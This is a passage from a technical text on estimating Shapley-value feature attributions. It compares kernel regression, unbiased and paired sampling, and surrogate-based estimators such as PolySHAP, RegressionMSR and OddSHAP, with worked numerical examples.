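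In the three-feature regression, all six weights are 1/3. Suppose the draws are {1}, {2} and {1, 3}, with R² values of 0.81, 0.69 and 0.82. The first draw gives $\phi_1=0.81$ and the second gives $\phi_2=0.69$. The third gives $\phi_1+\phi_3=0.82$, and since the three attributions sum to 0.92, $\phi_2=0.10$. Least squares averages the two values for feature 2, so the estimates are 0.81, 0.395 and −0.285. The true values are 0.59, 0.47 and −0.14.

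### XPER's version and its free intercept

Hué and colleagues adapt the regression to performance by running it separately for each test row. They regress the row's average score for each sampled subset on the presence indicators, with weights $w_s$, to get that row's attributions. They then average these over the rows to get the attributions for the whole metric.

The published algorithm uses the same subsets for every test row, and least-squares coefficients are linear in the outcomes. Averaging the rows' coefficients therefore gives the same answer as one regression on the averaged subset values. Anyone who wants only the whole metric's attributions can run that one regression instead, though this saves little computing.

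A more important difference is that their regression estimates the baseline as an intercept and doesn't require the attributions to sum to the known total. This can distort the results even without sampling. If the regression covers every subset except the empty and full ones, the differences between the features' attributions are still exactly right, but all the attributions are off by the same amount. In the three-feature regression, they come out as 0.74, 0.615 and 0.005 instead of 0.59, 0.47 and −0.14. The fitted baseline is −0.10 instead of zero, and the fitted R² of the full model is 1.26, which is impossible. This happens because R² rises quickly from one feature to two and then levels off, but the regression fits a straight line to the one- and two-feature subsets and extends it to zero and three features.

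The online textbook chapter *XPER* gives an example of this, running the package's kernel option on a loan model with six features and an AUC of 0.7869. The fitted baseline is 0.4645 instead of about 0.5, and the baseline and attributions sum to 0.7915. The program also prints 62, which is $2^6-2$, so it probably used every subset except the empty and full ones. If so, and if the true baseline is 0.5, each attribution is about 0.0067 too high. Correcting this lowers the attribution for credit history only slightly, from 0.311 to 0.304, but the attribution for being married falls from 0.006 to just below zero.

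The remedy uses the values of the empty and full subsets, which take little computation. One can impose the constraint, as in the steps above, or include these two subsets with a very large weight. The formula for $w_s$ divides by zero at their sizes, so the R package shapr replaces the infinite weights with $10^6$ by default, according to the documentation of its function *sample_coalition_table*.

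### Bias and undefined estimates

As the number of draws grows, the sampled regression converges to the Shapley values, a property called *consistency*. Mayer and Wüthrich point out that it is nevertheless not unbiased, because some samples give no unique answer. In the three-feature regression, a sample might contain only {1} and {2, 3}. Both subsets provide information about feature 1, but neither shows how to divide the rest between features 2 and 3, however often they are drawn. The table of predictors then lacks *full rank*. With $m$ draws, this happens with probability $3^{1-m}$, which is 1 in 9 for three draws and 1 in 19,683 for ten.

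This settles a question that earlier authors had left open, but in a rather technical way, and it doesn't show how far off the estimates are when they exist. In the three-feature regression, the estimates from all full-rank samples of a given size average exactly to the Shapley values. With four or more features, some bias can remain, because the same draws determine both the matrix in the regression and the outcomes it multiplies. If the sampling treats all features alike, the bias consists of giving some subset sizes more weight than others, on average. The bias shrinks in proportion to $1/m$, much faster than the random error.

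Mayer and Wüthrich also prove that the estimates are approximately normal in large samples. If draws are proportional to the kernel weight, $x$ is the vector of predictors for a random draw, and $e$ is what the true Shapley values leave unexplained of its value, then

$$\sqrt m\,(\hat\phi-\phi)\to N\bigl(0,\;J^{-1}IJ^{-1}\bigr),\qquad J=\mathrm E[xx^{\top}],\quad I=\mathrm E[e^2xx^{\top}].$$

Both matrices can be estimated from the sample. Because the drawing is symmetric, $J$ has a simple inverse, and the formula for a single feature reduces to

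$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_j)\approx\frac{4H^2}{m}\,\mathrm E\Bigl[e(S)^2\Bigl(\mathbf 1[j\in S]-\frac sq\Bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

This formula contains only the unexplained part $e(S)$, so steady contributions cause no error, whatever their size. If the subset values are an exact sum of separate contributions, the estimates are exact once the sample has full rank.

To check the theory, Mayer and Wüthrich used a game with four features in which $v(S)=\exp(\sum_{j\in S}\beta_j)-1$ and the coefficients are −0.5, 0.1, 0.8 and −0.2. The exact Shapley values are −0.603, 0.119, 0.945 and −0.240. They ran the sampled regression 1,000 times at each of five sample sizes, from 256 to 65,536 draws. The spread of the estimates agreed closely with the formula even at 256 draws, and they describe the bias as negligible. Their printed formula for the bias averages the absolute errors. For normal errors, that average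 would be about 80% of the standard deviation, so the reported figures are presumably averages of the signed errors. They kept only samples with full rank, but samples without full rank are too rare to matter with at least 256 draws from 14 possible subsets.

### An unbiased version and its price

In *Improving KernelSHAP* (2021), Ian Covert and Su-In Lee proposed a version that is always defined and always unbiased. The matrix $J$ depends only on how the subsets are drawn, so one can calculate it in advance instead of estimating it. Only the part that involves the subset values then comes from the sample. For draws proportional to the kernel weight, the estimate simplifies to

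$$\hat\phi_j=\frac Vq+\frac{2H}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m v(S_i)\Bigl(\mathbf 1[j\in S_i]-\frac{s_i}q\Bigr).$$

The unbiased version is also a direct average, with different probabilities for drawing subsets, and it has the same weakness. Its variance formula uses the whole value $v(S)$ where the ordinary regression's uses the unexplained part $e(S)$, and subtracts a small correction, $(\phi_j-V/q)^2/m$. The regression accounts for the other features' fitted contributions to each value, while in the unbiased version those contributions add noise.

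In the four-feature game, the first feature has a Shapley value of −0.603. The table gives the standard error of its estimate, calculated from the formulas for about 256 subset values.

| Estimator | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Kernel regression | 0.021 |
| Permutation sampling, 85 independent orders | 0.025 |
| Unbiased version | 0.064 |
| Unbiased version, with 1 added to every subset value | 0.145 |

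The unbiased version needs nine times as many draws as the ordinary regression for the same accuracy, and 47 times as many if the values are 1 higher. Covert and Lee also found it more variable in their experiments. The ordinary regression is the better choice when its bias is as small as in the four-feature check.

One can also remove the bias without this drawback by splitting the draws into two halves and fitting the ordinary regression to the first. One then subtracts the fitted sums from the values in the second half, applies the unbiased formula to the remainders, and adds the result to the fitted attributions. The final estimate is unbiased whatever the first half produced, because the correction has the right expectation for any fixed set of fitted numbers with the correct total. Swapping the halves and averaging the two estimates uses all the draws. The same correction works with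 a more flexible function, such as a polynomial or a set of trees, in place of the sum.

### Which subsets to draw

The regression converges to the Shapley values for any distribution that can draw every subset, provided the weights are $w_s/p(S)$. With a limited budget, the choice of distribution can matter more than anything else. Three are common. *Uniform drawing* gives every subset the same probability. *Kernel drawing* makes the probability proportional to $w_s$. *Drawing by size* picks each size from 1 to $q-1$ equally often and then a random subset of that size.

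The table compares them for 20 features and 2,088 draws.

| Subset sizes | Number of subsets | Share of kernel weight | Uniform: expected draws | Kernel: expected draws | By size: expected draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 19 | 40 | 30% | 0.08 | 620 | 220 |
| 2 or 18 | 380 | 16% | 0.76 | 327 | 220 |
| 3–7 or 13–17 | 275,538 | 40% | 549 | 841 | 1,099 |
| 8–12 | 772,616 | 14% | 1,538 | 300 | 549 |

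When subsets are drawn uniformly, nearly three quarters of them have between 8 and 12 features, and there is a 92% chance that none has 1 or 19. The regression then has no data on the subsets that carry 30% of the weight. In the other 8% of samples, a subset of size 1 or 19 dominates the regression. A subset of size 1 has 48,620 times the weight of a subset of size 10, so one such draw has about five times the weight of the other 2,087 combined. The regression then fits that one value almost perfectly and sets the feature's attribution close to what the feature achieves alone.

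More draws eventually fix this, but 20 features would need a great many. If the unexplained parts are about equally large at every subset size, uniform drawing needs about 870 times as many draws in the long run as either of the other two methods. Enumerating all the subsets would take less computation.

According to the documentation for Alibi, a Python library for explaining models, kernel drawing emphasizes very small and very large subsets because most of the information about a feature comes from leaving out that feature alone, or everything except that feature. This is often a reasonable guess, but the Shapley value gives each subset size the same total weight. If the important interactions appear only in middle-sized subsets, kernel drawing samples too few of them.

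Drawing from the kernel also produces repeated subsets. In the example, the 620 draws of size 1 or 19 come from only 40 subsets, so each turns up about 15 times. Storing the results avoids repeated evaluations, but the repeated draws still add no new information. It is more efficient to evaluate every subset of the smallest and largest sizes and sample the rest. With 20 features, sizes 1, 2, 18 and 19 contain 420 subsets and account for 45% of the kernel weight. Evaluating all 420 leaves 1,668 draws for the other sizes.

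Drawing by size has the best theoretical support. Christopher Musco and R. Teal Witter arrived at it in 2024 through *leverage scores*, a standard tool for choosing which rows of a large regression to keep. A row's leverage score is the largest share of the fitted sum of squares that the row could account for under any choice of coefficients. A row with a high score may hold information that no other row has, so a sample should be likely to include it. In the kernel regression, a subset of size $s$ has a leverage score of $1/\binom qs$. The scores at each size therefore sum to 1, so drawing in proportion to them means choosing every size equally often. The regression weights are then proportional to $1/(s(q-s))$. For 20 features, these weights vary only by a factor of about five.

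Musco and Witter prove that, for any fixed probability of success, a number of subset values on the order of $q\log q+q/\varepsilon$ is enough to ensure

$$\sum_{j=1}^q(\hat\phi_j-\phi_j)^2\le\varepsilon\,\gamma\sum_{j=1}^q\phi_j^2.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weighted sum of squares that the regression on all subsets leaves unexplained, divided by the sum that it explains, after subtracting the line that an equal split would give. The first term, $q\log q$, makes the sample varied enough for the regression to have a reliable solution. The second controls the error. The required sample size grows only slightly faster than the number of features, and the error is smaller when the performance metric is closer to a sum of separate contributions. The result doesn't directly give the number of evaluations to run, because it leaves out constant factors and $\gamma$ is unknown in advance. The method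 also samples without replacement, which avoids repeat evaluations.

It isn't clear which distribution XPER draws subsets from. Hué and colleagues write that each subset is selected randomly from the set of all subsets, without giving probabilities, and then apply the weights $w_s$. Those weights are correct only if subsets are drawn uniformly. The textbook chapter describes drawing with the kernel weights, and the instructions for the XPER package don't specify a distribution. A program that drew subsets in proportion to $w_s$ and then weighted them by $w_s$ would apply the weight twice and converge to the wrong answer. With 20 features, 94% of its result would come from subsets of size 1 and 19.

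The accuracy test that Hué and colleagues report for their recommended budget can't show whether uniform drawing is good enough. With 20 features, that budget covers 0.2% of the subsets (they write "about 2%"). The test uses R² and a model that is a sum of separate functions of the features, so each subset's value is a sum of terms that each involve at most two features. For such values, the difference $\bar v_s^{+j}-\bar v_s^{-j}$ is linear in $s$. The middle sizes then have the same average difference as all the sizes together, so leaving out the extremes causes no bias, and neither does the free intercept. These conclusions don't carry over to the AUC of a boosted-tree model, where a feature may add a great deal on its own and almost nothing to a large subset.

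Users can tell which distribution their program samples from by counting the sampled subsets that contain exactly one feature. With 20 features and 2,088 draws, including repeats, there should be none or perhaps one such subset under uniform drawing, about 110 under drawing by size, and about 310 under kernel drawing.

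## Pairing each sampled subset with its complement

Evaluating each sampled subset together with its *complement*, the set of features it lacks, usually makes both ways of sampling much more accurate. For orderings, this means adding the features in a random order and then in the reverse order. The last features in one order are the first in the other, so the two orders pass through complementary subsets.

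Covert and Lee proposed such pairs for kernel regression in *Improving KernelSHAP*. In their tests, to attribute single predictions with the same accuracy, regression without pairing needed 12.7 times as many samples as regression with pairing on census data, 7.4 times as many on bank marketing data, 13.7 times on German credit data and 2.5 times on breast cancer data. Pairing also sped up every estimator of SAGE values they tried. When Mitchell and colleagues compared methods on six tabular datasets, pairing each sampled ordering with its reverse had the lowest error of the older methods on all six.

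### The part of the score that doesn't matter

Every subset value is the sum of an odd part and an even part:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(\bar S)}2,\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(\bar S)}2,$$

where $\bar S$ is the complement of $S$. Replacing $S$ with $\bar S$ reverses the sign of the odd part and leaves the even part unchanged. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, use this split to explain why pairing works: the Shapley values depend only on the odd part.

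In the enumeration formula, a subset and its complement always have equal and opposite weights in a feature's Shapley value. With $s$ for the size of $S$, pairing them up gives

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\ni j}\frac{v(S)-v(\bar S)}{s\binom qs}.$$

This formula uses only differences between complements, so the even part cancels. In the three-feature regression of Bell and colleagues, feature 1 alone has an R² of 0.81 and the other two features together have 0.69. The odd part of the 0.81 is half the difference, 0.06, and the even part is half the sum, 0.75. The even part has no effect on any Shapley value, but without pairing it adds noise to the estimates.

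Averaging a feature's gains over an order and its reverse removes this noise exactly. The even part contributes equal and opposite amounts to the two gains, while the odd part contributes the same amount to both, so the average is the odd part's gain. For feature 1, the six possible orders form three pairs.

| Order and its reverse | Feature 1's gains | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1 | 0.81 and 0.23 | 0.52 |
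| 1, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 1 | 0.81 and 0.23 | 0.52 |
| 2, 1, 3 and 3, 1, 2 | 0.23 and 1.25 | 0.74 |

The pair averages have a variance of 0.011, compared with 0.077 for the average of two independent orders. Reaching a standard error of 0.01 takes 108 pairs, or 216 orders, instead of 1,535 independent orders.

The remaining error comes entirely from the three-way interaction of −0.44. In any order, the last feature added receives all of it. When an order is paired with its reverse, a feature 1 that starts at either end is last in one of the two orders, so its average includes −0.22. If it is in the middle, it is never last and receives none of the interaction. Its correct share is a third, or −0.147, so the pair average is too low by 0.073 two times out of three and too high by 0.147 the third time. If the suspicious R² of −0.43 for feature 3 alone is replaced with 0.19, the interaction shrinks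 to 0.18, and pairing reduces the variance by a factor of 20 instead of 7.

### Exact answers when features interact only in twos

Suppose two features add an extra amount $a$ to the score when both are present, and we credit each with $a/2$ whenever it is present. The total credit is correct if both features are present or both are absent, and too high by $a/2$ if only one is present. If a subset contains exactly one of the two features, its complement does too. The error is therefore the same for both subsets, which means it belongs to the even part, and pairing removes it. If no interaction involves more than two features, pairing leaves only a sum of the features' separate contributions.

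Mayer and Wüthrich prove that if $v$ has no interactions above order two, one random order and its reverse give every Shapley value exactly. The SHAP package's documentation already stated this, but they found no published proof. They also prove that, under the same condition, paired kernel regression is exact once the sample contains $q-1$ linearly independent subsets and their complements. With 20 features, either method needs only 38 subset values besides those of the empty and full sets.

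They also suggest using the regression to test whether $v$ has interactions above order two, but the test can miss some. If the regression gives the same answer for every possible choice of $q-1$ independent subsets, this shows only that the odd part of $v$ is a sum of separate contributions, which is enough for the estimates to be exact. For example, suppose that four features score 1 when an even number of them are present and 0 otherwise. Complements then always have equal scores, so the paired regression returns zero for every feature, whichever subsets it uses. These answers are correct, even though the score contains a four-way interaction.

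Pairing also simplifies the regression. The two subsets in a pair give a single equation,

$$\sum_{j\in S}\phi_j\approx\frac{v(S)-v(\bar S)+V}{2},$$

where $V$ is the total to divide. In the three-feature regression, the pair {1} and {2, 3} gives $\phi_1\approx(0.81-0.69+0.92)/2=0.52$. The other two pairs give 0.395 for feature 2 and −0.215 for feature 3. These three numbers sum to 0.70 instead of 0.92, and the missing 0.22 is half the size of the three-way interaction. The regression divides it equally among the features, which gives the exact values of 0.59, 0.47 and −0.14.

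*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) extends the result to scores with interactions of any order. It compares kernel regression with a regression that also has a term for every pair of features. The two give identical estimates of the Shapley values if they use the same paired sample and it is large enough to determine all their coefficients. With 20 features, the pair terms then add 190 coefficients to the original 20 without changing the attributions.

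The odd and even parts also explain this. If a fitted function misses the odd part of $v(S)$ by $a$ and the even part by $b$, its errors for $S$ and $\bar S$ are $a+b$ and $b-a$, and their squares sum to $2a^2+2b^2$. The regression therefore fits the two parts separately, and the terms for pairs of features improve only the even fit.

*PolySHAP* conjectured that the same happens at higher orders, and Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues proved it. For any odd $k$, a paired fit with interactions up to order $k+1$ gives the same Shapley values as one that stops at order $k$. With 20 features, going from third to fourth order would add 4,845 terms without changing any attribution.

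### A difference between paired orders and paired regression

Often only some features have complicated interactions. Sampling feature orders always divides the total correctly between parts of the score that share no features, a property Mayer and Wüthrich call *additive recovery*. Adding the reverse of each sampled order also makes the individual attributions exact within every part whose interactions involve at most two features, whereas paired kernel regression has neither property.

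Their example has five features. Features 1 and 2 interact only with each other, while features 3, 4 and 5 interact in a more complicated way among themselves. One order of the features and its reverse give the exact values for features 1 and 2, −0.815 and −0.183. The regression with 100 sampled pairs estimates feature 1's value as −0.859. This may be because feature 1 happens to be in more of the subsets where features 3, 4 and 5 do well, so the regression attributes part of their interaction to feature 1.

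Five features have only 15 distinct pairs, so the 100 draws probably included all of them. The error must then come mainly from drawing some pairs more often than the regression weights specify. Sampling without replacement would avoid this error in an example this small. With many features, most pairs remain unsampled, and the complicated features can still affect the estimates for the simple ones.

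The single pair of orders is far off for the features that do interact in threes. For example, it gives 1.48 for feature 4, whose Shapley value is 0.60. Paired orders are therefore most useful when a few features have complicated interactions and the rest don't. Mayer and Wüthrich also tested a ten-feature game that doesn't divide this way. Paired orders were more accurate than the regression for the same number of sampled pairs. But a pair of orders requires many more subset values than a pair of subsets, and the regression was more accurate for the same number of subset values.

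### Additive models under squared error

For one common class of models, paired samples divide R² exactly. Suppose that the prediction is a sum of one function per feature, $f(x)=\sum_jg_j(x_j)$. Linear regressions have this form, as do generalised additive models and boosted trees that split only once. In XPER, the kept and left-out terms come from unrelated rows, so the covariances between them are zero, and the expected squared error is

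$$-v(S)=C-2\sum_{j\in S}\mathrm{Cov}(y,g_j)+2\sum_{\substack{j<k\\ \text{same side}}}\mathrm{Cov}(g_j,g_k).$$

Here $C$ doesn't depend on $S$, and two features are on the same side if $S$ contains both or neither. No term involves more than two features, so paired sampling is exact.

The last sum is the same for $S$ and its complement, which makes it part of the even part. Only the covariances with the outcome affect the Shapley values, and dividing by the variance of the outcome gives each feature's share of R²:

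$$\phi_j=\frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(y,g_j)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}.$$

Hué and colleagues give this formula for a linear model with uncorrelated features, where $g_j=\hat\beta_jx_j$. The formula needs no extra terms when the features are correlated, because the features' covariances change the subset values but cancel out of the Shapley values.

For example, suppose the two features in the regression with coefficients 1 and 3 and a noise variance of 10 have a correlation of 0.5. The outcome then has a variance of 23. The expected squared error is 36 with no features, 28 with feature 1, 12 with feature 2 and 10 with both. Feature 1 therefore lowers the error by 8 if it is added first and by 2 if it is added second. A single order gives either 8 or 2, while averaging an order with its reverse always gives the correct value of 5. Feature 1's share of R² is 5/23, or 0.22, and the formula gives the same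 result because $\mathrm{Cov}(y,x_1)=2.5$.

Since the formula needs no sampling, it is mainly useful for checking software. An XPER program that uses paired sampling should reproduce the formula's results for any additive model, apart from small differences due to finite data.

The formula requires all the left-out values to come from the same background row. If a program draws each left-out feature's value from a different row, the numerator becomes $2\,\mathrm{Cov}(y,g_j)-\sum_{k\ne j}\mathrm{Cov}(g_j,g_k)$. For SAGE with marginal draws, it is $2\,\mathrm{Cov}(y,g_j)-\mathrm{Cov}(f,g_j)$. Paired sampling is exact in both cases because the subset values still have no interactions above order two.

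The guarantee does not hold when the model is refitted for each subset, even if the model is linear. The three-way interaction of −0.44 comes from refitted linear regressions, whose coefficients change with every subset. The guarantee also fails for non-additive models. Squaring the error multiplies the model's terms together, so a model with two-way interactions can produce interactions of up to order four in the performance. With AUC or accuracy, even an additive model can produce interactions of any order.

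### When pairing helps little

Suppose the only interaction is among $k$ features. In a single order, the last of them to be added gets the whole interaction. When an order is averaged with its reverse, the first and last of them get half each. The variance of this average is $(k-2)/(k-1)$ times that of the average of two independent orders. The ratio is 0 for two features, 1/2 for three, 3/4 for five and 8/9 for ten.

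Several interactions together can even make pairing harmful. If a model reaches its full AUC once any two of its three features are present, and otherwise stays at 0.5, the feature that comes second in an order gets all the credit. That feature also comes second in the reverse order, so the reverse order adds no information, and pairing doubles the variance for the same number of subset values. The same happens in a majority vote such as the US Electoral College, where an order of the states and its reverse always have the same deciding state, unless there is a tie.

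In general, the variance of a feature's gain is the sum of the variance from the odd part, $\sigma^2_{\text{odd}}$, and that from the even part, $\sigma^2_{\text{even}}$. With $R$ orders in total,

$$\text{independent orders: }\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{odd}}+\sigma^2_{\text{even}}}{R},\qquad\text{reversed pairs: }\frac{2\sigma^2_{\text{odd}}}{R}.$$

Pairing helps if the even part varies more than the odd part. In the three-feature regression, the even part accounts for 93% of the variance of feature 1's gains. A first batch of reversed pairs is enough to check this for any model. Half the sum of a feature's two gains is the odd part's gain, and half their difference is the even part's. If the half-sums vary more than the half-differences, independent orders are better.

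The same comparison applies to kernel regression, using the odd and even parts of what the fitted sum leaves unexplained. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that paired regression is never less accurate in large samples, but they compare $n$ pairs with $n$ single subsets, so the paired version uses twice as many subset values. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues note that pairing does not guarantee an improvement, because it halves the number of independent observations. But their own estimator, which adds selected interactions to the regression, was more accurate with pairing on every dataset they tested.

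The table shows how pairing affects the standard error, calculated for about 256 subset values, of the first feature's attribution (−0.603) in Mayer and Wüthrich's four-feature game.

| Estimator | Without pairing | With pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel regression | 0.021 | 0.002 |
| Permutation sampling | 0.025 | 0.003 |
| Unbiased version of the regression | 0.064 | 0.078 |
| Unbiased version, with 1 added to every subset value | 0.145 | 0.078 |

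Pairing makes the first two estimators far more accurate because this game has only weak interactions above order two. In the unbiased version, pairing cancels any constant added to the subset values, but the features' separate contributions still cause noise. Apart from a constant, these contributions belong to the odd part, so the complement mostly repeats them. *Improving KernelSHAP* concludes that pairing reduces the variance of each Shapley estimate from the unbiased version in every game. But the proof covers only an intermediate average, and the third row of the table is a counterexample. The conclusion holds if no subset value is negative, as with AUC and accuracy.

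### What a pair costs

With refitting, a pair takes two training runs. With XPER or marginal SAGE, the complement can require no additional predictions. Suppose a composite row has borrower A's loan amount and borrower B's other nine features. Scoring its prediction against A's outcome helps estimate the value of the loan amount alone, and scoring it against B's outcome helps estimate the value of the other nine features. If every test row also serves as a background row, the $n^2$ predictions for one subset are therefore the same ones needed for its complement. For the complement, SAGE averages them over the rows in A's role instead of B's before scoring.

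On the loan data, a pair then takes about five million predictions instead of ten million. Enumerating the 1,022 subsets between the empty and full ones takes 2.5 billion instead of 5.1 billion. Because the complements take no extra predictions, pairing can't make permutation sampling less accurate for the same number of predictions, and in large samples the same is true of kernel regression. The saving is smaller with only 100 background rows, because the existing predictions let us score the complement against only 100 outcomes, and a more precise value would require new predictions.

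## Fitting a flexible model to the sampled subset values

The kernel regression estimator describes the sampled subset values with a sum of one number per feature. A *surrogate* can be more flexible than that, as long as we can still compute its Shapley values exactly. The newest estimators share a plan:

1. Sample subsets and compute their values, as before.
2. Fit a function $g(S)$ to the pairs of $S$ and $v(S)$. Its only inputs are the $q$ presence indicators, so it learns how the score depends on which features are present.
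3. Compute the Shapley values of $g$, without running the original model again.

If $g$ predicts the unsampled values well, the resulting attributions are almost as good as those from full enumeration. If it predicts them badly, only some methods still approach the correct attributions as the sample grows.

### Adding products of indicators

PolySHAP, the polynomial version of kernel regression, adds a term for each of a chosen set of interactions:

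$$g(S)=v(\emptyset)+\sum_{T}a_T\,\mathbf 1[T\subseteq S].$$

Here $T$ runs over the single features and the chosen groups of features, and a group's term counts only when all its members are present. The regression uses the kernel weights $w_s$ and requires the coefficients to sum to $V$. The Shapley values of $g$ are then

$$\hat\phi_j=\sum_{T\ni j}\frac{a_T}{|T|}.$$

Each feature in a group gets an equal share of the group's coefficient because, when features are added in random order, each is equally likely to come last and complete the group. In the three-feature regression of Bell and colleagues, a polynomial with all seven terms gives feature 1 a coefficient of 0.81 on its own, −0.58 with feature 2, 0.44 with feature 3 and −0.44 with both. The Shapley value of feature 1 is therefore 0.81 − 0.58/2 + 0.44/2 − 0.44/3 = 0.59.

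Fumagalli, Witter and Musco prove that the method is consistent whichever interactions it includes. The kernel regression on all subsets finds the sum of separate feature contributions closest to $v$, and the coefficients of that sum are the Shapley values. Fitting the closest polynomial to $v$ first, and then the closest sum to that polynomial, gives the same sum because every such sum is also an allowed polynomial. A poor choice of interactions therefore makes the estimates noisier but doesn't stop them from converging.

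The difficulty is the number of terms. Fitting $t$ terms to $m$ subset values by regression takes on the order of $mt^2+t^3$ operations and requires more subset values than terms. Including all interactions up to order three gives 1,350 terms for 20 features and 166,750 for 100.

Paired sampling further raises the minimum number of subset values. Pairing already removes the effect of two-way interactions, so only the third-order terms can improve the estimates. Each pair gives one equation for the odd part of the polynomial, which for 20 features has 20 first-order coefficients, 1,140 third-order coefficients and one constraint. The fit therefore needs at least 1,159 pairs, or 2,318 subset values, to have a unique solution.

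A model can include only some of the third-order interactions, but the missing ones can matter a great deal. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco attributed the predictions of a random forest that estimates house prices from 15 features. Compared with paired kernel regression, adding half of the third-order interactions reduced the mean squared error by a factor of five, and adding all of them reduced it by a factor of about 1,900. For a neural network that classifies film reviews, adding all of them reduced the error by only a quarter. With 60 or more features, their budgets allowed few third-order terms and the gains were modest.

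### Trees that find the interactions

Boosted trees can learn interactions without being given a list of them. Each split tests whether one feature is in the subset, and a path with splits on several features captures an interaction among them. The fitting procedure adds splits only where they improve the fit, so the number of possible interactions doesn't limit it.

The Shapley values of a tree come from its leaves. Suppose that a subset reaches a leaf with value $\ell$ only if it contains $a$ particular features and lacks $b$ others. As we add features in a random order, the subset reaches the leaf when the last of the $a$ features arrives, provided that none of the $b$ has come first. It leaves again when the first of the $b$ arrives. Counting orders gives each of the $a$ features a credit of

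$$\ell\,\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}$$

and each of the $b$ features a debit of $\ell\,a!\,(b-1)!/(a+b)!$. Adding these up over all leaves and trees gives the exact Shapley values of the surrogate.

The fitted model's Shapley values can differ from those of $v$ however many subsets are sampled. For example, a small tree fitted to all eight subset values of the three-feature regression splits on feature 1 and, where feature 1 is absent, on feature 2. Its leaves hold average R² values of 0.87 with feature 1, 0.69 with feature 2 but not feature 1, and −0.22 with neither. The tree's Shapley values are 0.63, 0.45 and 0, which sum to 1.08, while the correct values are 0.59, 0.47 and −0.14. More sampling cannot help, because the tree has already used every subset. A larger tree would reproduce all eight values, but 20 features give about a million values, and no practical set of trees reproduces them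 all.

Landon Butler and colleagues introduced a method of this type, ProxySPEX, in 2025. It fits boosted trees, rewrites them as a sum of simple interaction terms, keeps the largest terms and computes the Shapley values from those. Witter, Liu and Musco point out in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) that ProxySPEX is neither consistent nor unbiased. They report that it is more accurate than kernel regression with up to about five subset values per feature, but less accurate when the number of subset values is moderate or large.

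### Correcting the surrogate's errors

Witter and colleagues' own method, RegressionMSR, also fits trees but then applies the same correction that removes the bias of kernel regression. By linearity, the Shapley values of $v$ are those of the surrogate plus those of the residual $v-g$. In the tree example, the residuals have Shapley values of −0.04, 0.02 and −0.14, and adding these to the tree's gives the correct answer. With a sample, we estimate the residual's Shapley values by direct averaging:

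$$\hat\phi_j=\phi_j(g)+\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\frac{\alpha_j(S_i)}{p(S_i)}\bigl[v(S_i)-g(S_i)\bigr].$$

Here $p(S)$ is the probability of drawing $S$, and $\alpha_j(S)$ is the weight of $S$ in the enumeration formula for feature $j$.

Suppose first that $g$ is fixed before the draws. The expected value of each term in the average is

$$\sum_S p(S)\,\frac{\alpha_j(S)}{p(S)}\bigl[v(S)-g(S)\bigr]=\phi_j(v)-\phi_j(g).$$

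Adding $\phi_j(g)$ leaves exactly $\phi_j(v)$, however bad the surrogate is. The variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_j)=\frac1m\Bigl(\sum_S\frac{\alpha_j(S)^2}{p(S)}\bigl[v(S)-g(S)\bigr]^2-\bigl[\phi_j(v)-\phi_j(g)\bigr]^2\Bigr),$$

so halving every residual reduces the variance by a factor of four. For example, take 20 features, 2,088 draws by size and an AUC of 0.5–0.75. Direct averaging of the raw values had a standard error of 0.036. If the surrogate's residuals have a typical size of 0.01 at every subset size, the standard error falls to about 0.0006.

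The argument fails if we fit $g$ to the same draws that we use for the correction. Trees fit the values they are trained on more closely than other values, so the residuals there are smaller and the correction is too weak. In the extreme case, trees that reproduce their training values exactly have no residuals, and the correction is zero. *Cross-fitting* avoids this by swapping the roles of separate parts of the sample, as with the two halves for kernel regression. Witter and colleagues split the sample into ten parts, fit a surrogate to nine and correct it with the tenth. They repeat this with each part held out in turn and average the ten unbiased estimates.

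When subsets are sampled without replacement, the trees have never seen a held-out subset, so its residual tends to be larger than the average over all subsets, which include the training ones. Witter and colleagues' program therefore counts the residuals of the training subsets exactly and uses the held-out residuals to represent only the unevaluated subsets. This matters most with few features, because the sample then covers a large share of all subsets. If the program also counts the empty and full subsets exactly, the attributions sum to $V$, because every other subset's weights cancel in the total.

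For kernel regression, the correction is exactly zero when it uses the same sample as the fit, because the equation that determines the best-fitting sum already sets the weighted average of its residuals to zero. Kernel regression therefore converges to the right answer without a separate correction, while trees need one.

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues ran boosted trees with and without the correction on eight prediction tasks, with about 100 subset values per feature. The correction lowered the mean squared error on all eight, by a factor of 1.4 to 12. Witter and colleagues compared cross-fitting with using the whole sample for both the fit and the correction, at 40 subset values per feature. Cross-fitting roughly halved the trees' error in estimating Shapley values but took five to eight times as long. It brought no consistent gain with a linear surrogate.

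The surrogate's flexibility also matters. When Witter and colleagues attributed the predictions of forests and neural networks, the linear surrogate's error in predicting new subset values soon stopped falling as the sample grew, while the tree surrogate's error kept falling. With small samples, the tree surrogate had too little data to learn from, and the corrected estimates could be worse than those from kernel regression. The choice of test models also helped, because tree surrogates have an inherent advantage when the model under study is itself made of trees, as Fumagalli, Witter and Musco note. Even so, RegressionMSR did poorly on one of their synthetic datasets, which has 60 features in correlated groups.

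### Using trees only to choose the terms

OddSHAP, the estimator of Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, combines the polynomial's consistency with the trees' ability to find interactions. It starts from the fact that only the odd part of the score affects the Shapley values. A product of three presence indicators has both an odd and an even part, so a polynomial in those products can't leave out the even part. OddSHAP uses *Fourier terms* instead. The term for a group $T$ is

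$$\chi_T(S)=(-1)^{|S\cap T|},$$

which is 1 if $S$ contains an even number of the group's members and −1 if it contains an odd number. Replacing $S$ with its complement reverses the sign if the group has an odd number of members and changes nothing if it has an even number. Each term is therefore purely odd or purely even, and the even ones can go. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Sample pairs of complementary subsets and compute their values.
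2. Fit boosted trees to them, rewrite the trees in Fourier terms, and list the terms for groups of three, five or more features, in odd sizes only.
3. Keep the terms with the largest coefficients, as many as bring the total, including the $q$ single-feature terms, to one for every ten subset values.
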